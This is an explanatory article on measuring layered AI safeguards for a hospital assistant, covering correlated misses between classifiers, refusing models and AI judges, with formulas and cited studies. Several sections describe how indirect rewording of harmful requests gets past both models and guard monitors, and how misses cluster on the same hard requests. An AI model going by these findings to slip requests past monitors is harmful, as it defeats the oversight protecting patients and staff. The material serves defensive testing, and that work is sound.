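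The guard's share of refusals can overstate how much harm the guard prevents. In the hospital's test, the input classifier blocked 80 requests and the model refused 16 of the remaining 20, so the classifier's share was 80 out of 96, or 83%. But the model would have refused 90 of the 100 requests without any classifier, so the classifier stopped only six more. The hospital needs the share to check that the guard is working at all, and the comparison with the unprotected model to see what the guard adds. Finding out whether guards in general catch the requests that models answer would take a separate measurement.

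Recording each layer's share of blocks takes almost no effort. Each layer should write its own identifying code to the log whenever it blocks something, because searching for messages that resemble the guard's could count the model's refusals as guard blocks.

### Checking that every channel has a reader

The hospital can look for gaps by listing every way content enters or leaves the model and noting which classifier receives it. This table assumes that both classifiers accept only text, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, and that the IT department is considering a new model that accepts images.

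| Channel | Input classifier | Output classifier | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed question | Reads it | Reads it with the answer | Nothing further |
| Earlier messages in the conversation | Reads them only if the hospital sends them | Reads them only if the hospital sends them | Send the conversation to both |
| Long patient notes pasted into a question | May receive only part | May receive only part | Compare the length limits and split long text |
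| Hospital policies that the system looks up | Does not read them, because it runs before the search | Reads only their effect on the answer | Check documents when staff add them, or run another check after the search |
| Photographs and scans | Cannot read them | Reads only the answer | Keep uploads off, or add a guard that reads images |
| Answer or draft letter | Not applicable | Reads it | Nothing further |
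| The model's reasoning, if staff can open it | Not applicable | Reads it only if the hospital sends it | Hide it from staff, or send it to the classifier |
| Actions through tools | Not applicable | Not applicable | None today; add permissions and an action check before connecting any tool |

The table records what should happen, so the team also needs to test each route. On a test copy of the system, the team can take a typed request that the guard reliably blocks and send the same content through every other input channel. The guard's own code should appear in the log each time. If the assistant refuses but the code is missing, the refusal came from the model, and the guard may never have received the content. The team should also send harmless content through the same channels, since a guard that blocks every scan would pass the first test.

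To test the output classifier, the team can replace the model's answer with a prepared harmful one and check that the classifier stops it. This is faster than waiting for the model to produce a harmful answer, which would also miss any channel the model did not use.

The hospital should repeat the check whenever it adds a feature or changes the model. If the IT department installed the new model and turned on photo uploads, a nurse could photograph a drug chart and ask about it. The input classifier would receive the typed question but not the text on the chart.

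## Calculating with layers that fail together

If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their misses are unrelated, the second layer misses 10% of what the first lets through, so 1% of harmful requests get past both. This multiplication makes stacked guardrails look very effective, and it appears in current guidance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) gives an example in which a model resists 60% of users' attempts to override its instructions, an input classifier catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, get past all three.

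However, the same three figures are consistent with any result from 0% to 30%, depending on how much the misses overlap. Darapaneni and colleagues warn that layers from the same model family, or layers that cannot read the same language, fail together. They still consider multiplication the right starting point because it shows which attacks only one layer can stop. That is a good reason to multiply, but 6% is still not a safe estimate for a real stack.

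### The formula for two layers

An exact calculation of the joint miss rate uses two values for each harmful request, A and B. A is 1 if the first layer misses the request and 0 otherwise, and B is defined the same way for the second layer. The average of A is the first layer's miss rate, p1, and the average of B is the second's, p2. The product A × B is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate.

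The covariance of A and B measures how far the two marks tend to be 1 together. By definition, it is the average of the product minus the product of the averages:

covariance = joint miss rate − p1·p2

The correlation of misses, φ, is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of A and B. A mark that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Putting this into the first equation and rearranging gives:

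joint miss rate = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

The first term is the product of the miss rates. The second corrects for misses that coincide and is zero when φ is 0.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured φ for pairs of AI models that judged whether to block an agent's actions, and the median was 0.43. For two layers that each miss 10%, this gives:

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.43 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.09 ≈ 0.049

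The joint miss rate is about 4.9%, nearly five times the rate obtained by multiplying the two layers' miss rates. The second layer now misses 49% of what the first lets through. The second layer is still worth having because it halves the number of harmful requests that succeed, but this is far short of the tenfold reduction a hospital might have planned on.

Multiplying the miss rates underestimates the joint miss rate by a larger factor as the layers improve. If each layer missed only 1% and φ stayed at 0.43, multiplication would give a joint miss rate of 0.01%. The formula gives 0.44%, about 44 times as much.

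In the hospital's test, the input classifier missed 20 of 100 harmful requests, the model missed 10, and both missed the same 4. If the misses were unrelated, the expected overlap would be 2, so φ is (0.04 − 0.02) ÷ 0.12, or about 0.17. With so few requests, the extra overlap could be chance, since two unrelated layers with these miss rates would share at least 4 misses about 11% of the time. φ could have been at most 0.67 here, because the layers cannot share more than the model's 10 misses. Only layers with equal miss rates can reach a φ of 1, so a low φ between a strong layer and a weak one is less reassuring than it looks.

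*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) points out that the formula also requires both layers to judge the same input. If one layer rewrites the request or adds instructions to it, the next layer judges a different input. The hospital's input classifier passes text on unchanged, so the formula works for the classifier and the model.

Two layers that make the same mistakes protect patients less, but they also refuse fewer of the nurses' harmless questions. The hospital's classifier and model together turn away 1.5% of harmless questions if they never object to the same one, but only 1% if the model refuses only questions that the classifier would also have blocked.

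Three layers can have the same φ for every pair and still let through different numbers of harmful requests. Suppose each layer misses 100 of 1,000 harmful requests and every pair shares 49 misses, which gives each pair a φ of 0.43. If all three pairs share the same 49 misses, those 49 requests get past the whole stack. If each layer instead shares 49 misses with one of the others, a different 49 with the remaining one, and has 2 of its own, no requests get past all three. The hospital has to count the requests that every layer misses, because it cannot calculate that number from the pairs.

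### Why separately built protections fail on the same inputs

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when they began to use programs to control aircraft and shut down nuclear reactors. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains why multiplying failure rates was tempting. To be 99% confident that a safety program fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, engineers must see it handle about 4,600 realistic demands without a failure. To show the same confidence in a rate of one in a million, they would need about 4.6 million. If two teams could each write a program that fails once in 1,000 demands, and the failures were unrelated, both programs would fail on the same demand only once in a million, and engineers could reach that rate without millions of tests.

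In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately developed versions of a program fail independently. They ran 27 such versions on a million test cases each, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been unrelated. Using several versions still improved reliability on average, although people have often cited the result as a reason not to bother. Knight and Leveson calculated that groups of three versions, deciding by majority, would be on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Some groups were still considerably worse than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group.

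In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee explained why programs can fail together even when the teams that wrote them had no contact. Some inputs are harder than others, and most people who write a program to handle the hard ones get them wrong.

The same reasoning works for guardrails. Write θ(x) for the chance that a layer misses request x, and suppose that two layers have the same θ for every request. Suppose also that, on any one request, whether the first layer misses has no effect on whether the second does. Both then miss request x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all harmful requests gives:

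joint miss rate = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The last step uses the definition of variance, which measures how much θ differs from one request to another. Variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every request is equally hard. Otherwise, multiplying the two miss rates underestimates how often both layers miss.

Suppose two layers each screen 1,000 harmful requests, of which 900 are easy to catch and 100 are hard. Each layer misses 1% of the easy requests and 80% of the hard ones, or 9 + 80 = 89, so its overall miss rate is 8.9%. Multiplying the two overall rates gives 0.8% as the share that both layers miss, which is too low. If the layers fail independently within each group, both miss 0.01% of the easy requests and 64% of the hard ones, which is about 64 requests in 1,000, or 6.4%.

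The layers fail together because a request that the first layer misses is usually a hard one. Of its 89 misses, 80 are hard requests, and the second layer misses most of those too. This gives a φ of 0.69, even though the layers might have different makers, different code and no training data in common. A supplier may truthfully tell the hospital that its guard model was developed independently of the assistant's model, but this is not evidence that the two miss different requests. Both could struggle with a question written in ward abbreviations.

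Eckhardt and Lee's θ is an average over all the programs that teams might have written, which nobody can measure for a new project. Littlewood and Strigini's *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004) uses a more practical θ for network intrusion detection, the chance that a particular detector misses a particular attack under its working conditions. The hospital can estimate something similar for its model by sending it the same request many times.

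### When the layers find different requests hard

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to programs that teams produce by different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so there are two functions, θA and θB:

joint miss rate = pA·pB + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if requests that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. In this example, each layer has the same 8.9% miss rate as before, but the two tend to miss different requests.

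| Type of request | Share of harmful requests | Layer A misses | Layer B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 80% | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Hard for A only | 10% | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Hard for B only | 10% | 1% | 80% | 0.8% |
| All | 100% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 0.17% |

The joint miss rate falls from 6.4% to 0.17%, lower than the 0.8% for unrelated layers, but it isn't safe to count on this improvement. Littlewood and colleagues write that there seems to be no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application, and they call the one experiment in which they report finding it "rather a contrived one". The theory's more modest result is more useful. If two methods are equally good on average but find different things hard, a pair with one program from each should do better than a pair from a single method, even when the correlation is still positive.

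In practice, the available layers are rarely equally good. A second layer that misses 10% with a φ of 0.43 protects the hospital as well as an unrelated layer that misses 49%. The hospital should therefore prefer an unrelated guard that misses 30% of harmful requests, which would lower the joint miss rate to 3%, but not one that misses 60%, which would leave it at 6%.

These results apply to stacks in which any single layer can block a request. Some deployers might instead use a majority vote of three guard models to reduce false alarms, and then guards that miss different requests can let more harm through than guards that miss the same ones. If all three guards miss the same 10% of harmful requests, 10% get past the vote. But if each guard misses 10% and shares half of its misses with one of the other guards and half with the other, 15% of harmful requests get past two guards and therefore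 past the vote.

### Calculating by type of request

We can't fully know the functions θA and θB, because they cover every possible request. Littlewood and Strigini suggest estimating both layers' miss rates for each type of attack, multiplying the two rates within each type, and adding up the results. This gives the right answer if, within each type, at least one of the two layers has the same chance of missing each request.

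Suppose the hospital's 100 test requests covered three subjects.

| Subject | Requests | Classifier misses | Model misses | Shared misses if unrelated within the subject | Most misses they could share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing medicines | 40 | 16 | 4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Looking up a colleague's records | 30 | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Harming a patient | 30 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total | 100 | 20 | 10 | 1.9 | 6 |

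The calculation predicts about 2 shared misses, and the test found 4. Chance could explain the difference in a test this small. If it doesn't, the likely reason is that each subject still contains both easy and hard requests. The team could divide the requests further, for example by language, but it would need many more requests to do so.

The last column needs no assumption about correlation. For each subject, the misses two layers share can't exceed the misses of the better layer, so the hospital can take the lower number for each subject and add them up. This gives a ceiling of 6% on shared misses, whereas the overall miss rates give a ceiling of 10%. The ceiling is useful when a guard's maker publishes only separate miss rates by subject, provided that the maker's test requests resemble the hospital's. It doesn't show which of two good pairs is better, so the hospital would still have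 to compare their lists of misses.

### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers approached the same problem through records of equipment failures. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several protections, as when a flood stops both of a reactor's backup pumps. The beta factor, β, is the share of a component's failures that come from shared causes. It dates from 1974, and *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, found 20 versions of it. IEC 61508, a cross-industry safety standard, uses one of them.

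For two similar components that each fail with probability p, the basic method splits p into a shared part, βp, and a separate part, (1 − β)p. Both components fail if the shared cause strikes or if each happens to fail separately:

joint failure rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If two layers each miss 10% and β is 20%, shared failures contribute 2% and separate failures contribute 0.08², or 0.64%, for a joint miss rate of about 2.6%. A third layer like the first two would reduce it only to about 2.05%, and adding more layers could not bring it below 2%.

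That limit assumes that a shared cause always defeats every layer. Govardhan Rao and colleagues report that the basic method works well for two components when only one must function, but that with more components it predicts lower reliability than operators see. Later versions add parameters for causes that affect only some components. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) says that uncertainties can also lead analysts to overestimate the potential for common-cause failure in some cases.

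A deployer using the method also needs a value for β. Engineers take it from failure records or from checklists on which experts score defences such as physical separation, staff training and differences between components. A hospital installing its first guardrails has no such records, and the method in IEC 61508 is for hardware. The beta factor reasonably describes a server crash that disables both classifiers at once, but it is less suitable for a hard request, which one layer might miss 80% of the time and another 30%.

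### How many independent layers a stack is worth

A φ of 0.43 is unlikely to help a hospital manager decide anything. Yang offers a figure that is easier to picture, the number of independent layers that would let through the same share of harmful requests. Ecologists similarly describe a varied community by the number of equally common species that would be just as diverse.

The calculation starts with the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, g. For two layers, this is the square root of p1·p2. If n independent layers each missed a share g of harmful requests, their joint miss rate would be g^n. Setting this equal to the joint miss rate in the test and taking logarithms gives:

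n = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

For two layers that each miss 10% and together miss 4.9%, n is ln(0.049) ÷ ln(0.1), or about 1.3. The hospital's two layers are therefore equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers.

If the layers overlap completely, the joint miss rate equals the best layer's miss rate. The lower limit of n is therefore ln(lowest miss rate) ÷ ln(g). This limit is 1 when the layers have equal miss rates and higher otherwise.

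| Pair of layers | Miss rates | Joint miss rate | φ | Lower limit of n | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated misses | 10% and 10% | 1% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Yang's median correlation | 10% and 10% | 4.9% | 0.43 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Same requests hard for both | 8.9% and 8.9% | 6.4% | 0.69 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Different requests hard for each | 8.9% and 8.9% | 0.17% | −0.08 | 1 | 2.6 |
| The hospital's classifier and model | 20% and 10% | 4% | 0.17 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

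Anyone who quotes n should also quote its lower limit. One of the layers Yang tested was a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86% of the actions it should have blocked. If the hospital paired such a list with a layer that missed 10%, n would be at least 1.87, even if the list caught nothing that the other layer missed. In that case, a supplier could truthfully advertise the stack as close to two independent layers, although the list added no protection.

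A high n also does not mean that a stack is safe. Two unrelated layers that each miss half of all harmful requests have an n of 2, but together they let a quarter of those requests through. The pair with Yang's median correlation has an n of only 1.3 and lets through less than 5%. The hospital should use n to see how much the layers overlap, and the joint miss rate to decide whether the stack is good enough.

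If a test finds no request that both layers miss, the team can't calculate n exactly, because zero has no logarithm. It can only calculate a minimum for n, using the highest joint miss rate that is plausible given the test results. With no joint misses in 300 independent requests, that rate is about 1%.

### Three questions that need separate tests

All these calculations concern layers that receive the same request. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish this case from two others that people often mean when they say that safeguards fail together, and admit that they confused them in an earlier version of their paper.

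| Question | How the hospital would test it |
|---|---|
| Do two layers miss the same request? | Give both layers identical requests and compare the misses |
| Can the same harmful aim get past each layer separately? | Let testers pursue each aim against one layer at a time, in whatever words they choose |
| What gets past the whole stack? | Let testers pursue each aim against the complete assistant |

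Someone who wants to take opioids from a ward unnoticed might find one wording that the classifier passes but the model refuses, and another that the model would answer but the classifier blocks. Neither wording gets past both layers. But a team that tested the layers separately would record a failure of each on the same aim, and might wrongly conclude that the second layer added nothing.

The answers to the first two questions do not determine the answer to the third. Someone attacking the complete assistant needs a single wording that gets past every layer, which may be much harder to find than a separate wording for each. However, they can keep trying after a refusal, while the hospital's test sent each request only once. The 4% joint miss rate therefore describes the 100 requests tested, not the chance that a determined thief will succeed.

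The layers may also behave differently in combination, because one layer can change the input to the next. If the hospital added a layer that put a safety reminder before each question, the model would receive different input than it did when tested alone. For the same reason, test results for one order of the layers may not hold for another.

### Whether probabilities apply to deliberate attackers

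Some security specialists object to this whole way of reasoning. They argue that probability suits equipment that wears out, but not attackers, who choose their requests in order to succeed.

Littlewood and Strigini reply that although the attack is deliberate, the defender is still uncertain about what will happen. The hospital doesn't know who will misuse the assistant, what they will ask or when one of them will succeed. The attacker is also uncertain, because they don't know exactly where the system is weak. Engineers had the same argument about software twenty years earlier. Some people thought probability didn't apply to software either, because a faulty program fails every time it meets the same input in the same conditions. But nobody knew which inputs would arrive or which faults the program contained.

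In their reply, Littlewood and Strigini accept that intent makes a difference. An attacker who finds a way through may use it intensively until the defender closes it, so the rate of successful attacks can change considerably after the first one. Defenders can also learn much more from the past about vandalism by large crowds than about a single attack by a hostile government. For one-off events, Littlewood and Strigini treat a probability as a measure of how strongly someone believes something. They expect imprecise figures, and value the method mainly because it helps to compare designs and makes people state their assumptions so that others can criticise them.

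This is a convincing defence of using probabilities, but it does not make an old figure reliable against a new attacker. The joint miss rate and φ both depend on the mix of requests, and attackers choose the mix. In the example where the same 10% of requests were hard for both layers, the joint miss rate was 6.4%. If attackers learned to make half their requests hard, it would rise to 32% without any change to the layers. If they sent only hard requests, it would be 64%. Yang therefore claims the measured correlations only for the test cases, which nobody had adapted to defeat the layers.

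The hospital can partly protect its calculation by checking the joint miss rate for the worst type of request as well as the average. For the two layers that were weak on different requests, no type had a joint miss rate above 0.8%, so an attacker would gain little by switching types. To do better, the attacker would have to find a type that was hard for both layers to catch and that the hospital had not tested.

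## Measuring whether the layers miss the same requests

In the hospital's first test, the input classifier caught 80 requests, but the model refused 74 of them anyway. The classifier caught 82% of the 90 requests the model refused, but only 60% of the 10 the model answered, which were the ones the hospital needed it to catch.

Ten answered requests are too few to rely on, since the true figure behind that 60% could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. Two studies from autumn 2026 measured this kind of overlap on hundreds of cases. Their results describe fixed sets of cases, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed used an attacker who adapted requests to defeat the layers.

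### Recall on the requests the model answers

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks and prepared three versions of each. The blunt version states the harmful aim outright, the direct version states it plainly, and the indirect version implies it. One version was the original text, and an AI model wrote the other two. Two people checked 100 of these sets and agreed that the aim had stayed the same in at least 97%. They usually identified the indirect version correctly but often confused the direct and blunt ones.

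Karne sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model from Google, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Gemma answered 12 of the 647 blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

Karne checked whether the indirect requests were milder, which could have made Gemma right to answer them. Gemma had refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one, and Karne had each of those answers graded against the original request. Two automated graders agreed that 297 of the 344 answers were harmful. Two people read a sample of 200 answers, and each judged at least 97% of the ones they graded to be harmful.

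Karne then ran seven monitors on the same requests. Four were text guards that read only the request, and three (two probes and a similar method called Latent Guard) read Gemma's internal activity. Karne set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary chat requests. As the wording grew blunter, every monitor caught more requests and Gemma answered fewer. The table gives the text guards' recall.

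| Text guard | Indirect, refused by Gemma | Indirect, answered | Direct, refused | Direct, answered | Blunt, refused | Blunt, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 83% | 35% | 95% | 50% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 91% | 69% | 99% | 75% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 89% | 73% | 100% | 75% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 78% | 39% | 77% | 42% |

All four guards did worse on the requests that Gemma answered, whatever the wording. The last column is based on only 12 requests, so its figures are rough.

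Someone who knew only a guard's overall recall would underestimate what reaches the user. Qwen3Guard flagged 40% of all indirect requests. If it had done equally well on the 340 that Gemma answered, it would have missed 60% of them, or 204. It actually flagged only 26% of those requests and missed about 252. On indirect requests, the correlation between misses (φ) is about 0.30 for Gemma and Qwen3Guard, and about 0.08 for Gemma and gpt-oss-safeguard. But gpt-oss-safeguard did much worse than Qwen3Guard on the direct requests that Gemma answered, so a hospital that tested only one style of wording could choose the wrong guard.

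The internal monitors had the same weakness. They caught 66% to 71% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused, but only 21% to 24% of those it answered.

Severity could explain some of the gap, since Gemma may answer less serious requests and the guards may also let them pass. When Karne divided the indirect requests into eight categories of harm, the four guards taken together still caught a larger share of the refused requests than of the answered ones in every category. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because severity can also vary within a category. The pattern also appeared with a second model, Qwen3-32B, although gpt-oss-safeguard's gap on indirect requests almost vanished.

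WildGuard missed 177 of the 344 requests when it was set to flag 1% of ordinary requests, and 39 when it was set to flag 10%. At the hospital's volume, the 10% setting would flag about 10,000 harmless questions a day. The 1% rate also depended on which ordinary requests Karne used. The thresholds that gave 1% on the first set flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of requests from a second collection of chats. When Karne adjusted WildGuard to flag only 1% of those, it missed 258 of the 344.

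A hospital can draw only limited conclusions from the study because all the requests were single messages in English, Gemma had no system prompt, and gpt-oss-safeguard applied a general policy instead of one written for a ward. Karne also did not test output classifiers, which might catch some of what these monitors missed.

### Why the model and the guards miss the same requests

Karne proposes that the model and the guards all treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. One piece of evidence comes from 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were blunt but answered when they were reworded with the same aim. Gemma's internal activity resembled its activity on known harmful requests much less for the reworded versions than for the blunt ones. The equivalent measure also fell in Qwen3Guard.

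Karne tested the idea more directly on Qwen3Guard. Karne calculated the average difference in the guard's internal activity between indirect and blunt requests, then added that difference to its activity while it processed unaltered indirect requests. The share it flagged rose from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had no effect. A difference calculated only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, which suggests that the guard was responding to bluntness more than to harm. This is good evidence for one guard, though Karne describes it as consistent with the explanation, not as proof. As a possible remedy, Karne also retrained guards to rely less on wording.

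*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) tested guards on instructions to a kitchen robot, changing only the stated reason for the task. When the reason merely implied harm, three text guards flagged between 0% and 6% of the instructions, while people recognised the harm in 82%. Most of the instructions were therefore clear enough for a person to understand, so ambiguity is a weak defence for guards that pass requests with an implied aim.

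But the people also labelled 10% of the harmless instructions as harmful. A hospital could not block harmless questions at that rate, though recognizing implied aims better would help it choose which requests to review.

### What a second guard added

Karne tested all 21 pairs of the seven monitors on the 344 requests, counting a request as flagged if either monitor flagged it. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108, compared with 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. But the pair also flagged 1.8% of ordinary requests, because each monitor added its own false alarms. When Karne loosened gpt-oss-safeguard until it alone flagged the same 1.8%, it missed 116. Adding WildGuard therefore accounted for only eight of the pair's 45 extra catches, and the rest came from flagging more requests.

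When each pair had to stay within 1% false positives, no pair used in this way beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone. All seven monitors together missed 184 requests, because each needed a stricter threshold to keep the combined false positive rate at 1%. Averaging two monitors' scores worked better for one pair, which missed 133 requests.

Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than they would have if their misses were unrelated. The excess was usually small. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, for example, missed 203 of the same requests, compared with a prediction of 180. The whole 95% interval was above the prediction for only four pairs, so the evidence that these monitors tend to miss the same requests is weaker than the count of 15 suggests.

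The excess was probably small because of how the requests were selected. All 344 had already gotten past Gemma with softer wording, and they were hard for most monitors. Shared difficulty is much easier to see in a set that mixes easy and hard requests.

### Rules and AI judges

Yang used a mixed set of 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as running a command or changing a file. Of these, 560 were labeled as actions that should be blocked. One layer consisted of 174 rules that match patterns in the text of an action. The others were four AI judges, three of them Claude models and one recorded as GPT-5.5. Each layer could allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or send it to a person for review.

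| Pair of layers | Miss rates | Joint miss rate if unrelated | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| The rules and a Claude judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

The number of actions both judges missed was nearly five times what multiplying their miss rates predicts, while the number missed by both the rules and the judge was close to the prediction. Yang later added a judge from another company, DeepSeek, but its misses overlapped with the other judges' misses about as much as the Claude models' misses overlapped with each other.

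Yang also measured what another layer adds to three judges. The result depended on how Yang counted actions that a layer sent for review. The figures below are for the three Claude judges.

| Layers | Dangerous actions missed, counting reviews as catches | Dangerous actions missed, counting reviews as misses |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude judges | 26 | 32 |
| Three Claude judges and GPT-5.5 | 5 | 19 |
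| Three Claude judges and the rules | 4 | 4 |

GPT-5.5 looks almost as useful as the rules if reviews count as catches, but far less useful if they count as misses. It sent 47 of the 560 dangerous actions for review, while the other layers sent between 2 and 17 each. Counting reviews as misses raises its own miss rate from 1.4%, by far the best of the judges, to 9.8%, which is ordinary among them.

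The rules helped the other groups of three judges too. Yang repeated the test for all four possible groups and totaled the dangerous actions that the three judges missed but each added layer caught. With reviews counted as misses, the rules caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. With reviews counted as catches, the totals were 31 and 21. Some actions appear more than once in these totals because the groups share members.

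Yang lists five conclusions that reversed when the counting method changed, all of which favoured GPT-5.5 when reviews counted as catches. "Reversed" is a little strong for some of them. For example, the value of GPT-5.5 as a fourth judge fell from 21 extra catches to 13 when reviews were not counted. But a buyer comparing two stacks could easily choose differently depending on the counting method.

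The right method depends on whether a person reviews the action before it happens. The hospital's reviewers read flagged requests only after the model has answered, so a referral does not prevent a harmful answer and counts as a miss.

A layer's own miss rate was also a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Yang extended the rules to cover more cloud-computing commands, which cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% with reviews counted as misses. The extended rules caught no additional action that any group of three judges had missed. Nearly all the actions they newly caught were ones that all four judges already blocked.

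The good result for rules needs some caution because the rules and the test cases came from the same project, which had added rules after seeing some of the cases. The rules missed 52.9% of 87 dangerous actions in an area they did not target. When Yang tried dangerous commands collected by another team, all the layers missed most of them, and the misses of the rules and the judges overlapped considerably more than on the original cases. On the original cases, the study found no sign that the rules and the judges shared misses, but it did not establish that they don't, because the test Yang had planned for showing independence failed.

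Fixed rules would probably help the hospital's assistant much less, because it answers free-form questions and runs no commands. The result would matter more if the hospital connected the assistant to its ordering system.

### Shared difficulty or a shared weakness

Two judges might miss the same action because it is hard for any layer to recognise as dangerous. They might also share a weakness that other kinds of layer lack, perhaps because they were trained on similar data. Adding a different kind of layer could make up for a weakness that judges share, but it would help much less with actions that are hard for any layer to recognise.

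Yang tried to separate the two explanations by scoring how difficult each action was. The score was the share of layers, other than the two judges being compared, that missed the action. When the score used only the other two judges, difficulty accounted for 53.9% of the excess joint misses with reviews counted as catches, and 61.8% with reviews counted as misses. When the score also included the rules, those figures fell to 31.8% and 48.1%.

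The data don't show which difficulty score is better. If all AI judges misread a certain kind of command, a score based on other AI judges will make that command look difficult because of their shared weakness. The rules have the opposite drawback, since an action that no rule covers may be obvious to a judge. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the difficulty of individual test items, but these more elaborate estimates would have the same problem because they would also depend on which layers produced the results.

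Yang also tested whether disguised commands fooled all the judges. If they did, two judges should miss disguised commands together more often than plain ones, but they missed them together less often. The comparison included at most three joint misses for any pair, so it could rule out only a strong effect.

Research outside safety found a smaller role for difficulty. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The average φ between two models' errors was 0.39, close to Yang's median for AI judges. A majority vote of all nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the nine had erred independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of that shortfall.

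Kohli measured difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about each item, whereas Yang measured it by what other layers missed. The two results can both be right, because what is hard for models may differ from what is hard for people. Neither result explains why a hospital's own layers miss the same requests, but the hospital can count those requests without knowing the cause.

### A test on the deployer's own data

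1. Write harmful requests on the subjects that matter to the service, in wording that ranges from blunt to indirect, and harmless requests in the same range. Set every threshold on separate harmless requests before running the test.
2. Run every layer on every case, including cases that an earlier layer would have blocked. Send each request to the model several times with the classifiers off, and run the output classifier on every answer.
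3. Keep one row for each case, with every layer's verdict, score and version. Karne found that gpt-oss-safeguard changed its verdict on 17% to 25% of requests from one run to the next, so keep the verdict from each run.
4. Decide for each request whether the model gave the harmful help. Then calculate each guard's recall separately for the requests the model answered and those it refused.
5. Count the requests that each pair of layers missed, and those that all the layers missed. Compare each count with the number expected if the misses were unrelated, and give an interval.
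6. Do all of this twice, counting referrals to a person first as catches and then as misses.
7. Leave out one layer at a time and count how many more harmful answers get through.

A model's version can change even when nobody has changed a setting. Yang requested one Claude model for 112 batches of cases, but a different version answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, only the model name recorded with each call showed the change. The hospital controls the files on its own servers, but it has the same problem if it uses an online model to grade answers.

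Suppose the hospital runs this test with 600 harmful requests, each with a different aim. The model answers 60 and refuses 540. The input classifier flags 480. It blocks 442 of these and sends the other 38 for later review.

| Measure | Counting referrals as catches | Counting referrals as misses |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier's recall on the 540 refused requests | 83% | 77% |
| Input classifier's recall on the 60 answered requests | 55% (95% interval 42–67%) | 42% (30–54%) |
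| Missed by both the classifier and the model | 27, or 4.5% (3.1–6.5%) | 35, or 5.8% (4.2–8.0%) |
| Expected if their misses were unrelated | 12 | About 16 |
| Also missed by the output classifier | 9, or 1.5% (0.8–2.8%) | 12, or 2.0% (1.1–3.5%) |

If referrals count as catches, the classifier's overall recall is 80%, the same as in the first test. But the classifier and the model share 27 misses, where 12 would be expected if they missed requests independently, and chance would almost never produce a difference that large. For this hospital, the right-hand column shows what reaches the ward.

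The seventh step shows how many harmful answers each classifier prevents that the rest of the stack would let through. With referrals counted as catches, 9 harmful answers get past the whole stack, and 27 would without the output classifier. If the output classifier alone would let through 18 of the 60 answers, the input classifier prevents 9 harmful answers and the output classifier prevents 18, even though the input classifier flagged 480 requests. Headline recall would therefore be a poor basis for choosing which classifier to improve if the hospital could improve only one.

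### Intervals and labels

Even a test of 600 requests leaves only 60 for the most important row of the table. With so few cases, the usual formula for a 95% interval, based on the bell curve, can be misleading. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that such intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 cases. When a test produces no misses, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which the table above uses, or a simple Bayesian one. Both are available in free software.

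The bootstrap, which resamples the results many times, is no safer in a small test. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also warns against it for fewer than 100 cases.

The intervals in the table assume 600 unrelated requests. Different wordings of the same aim are related, so Karne kept the three versions of each request together when calculating intervals.

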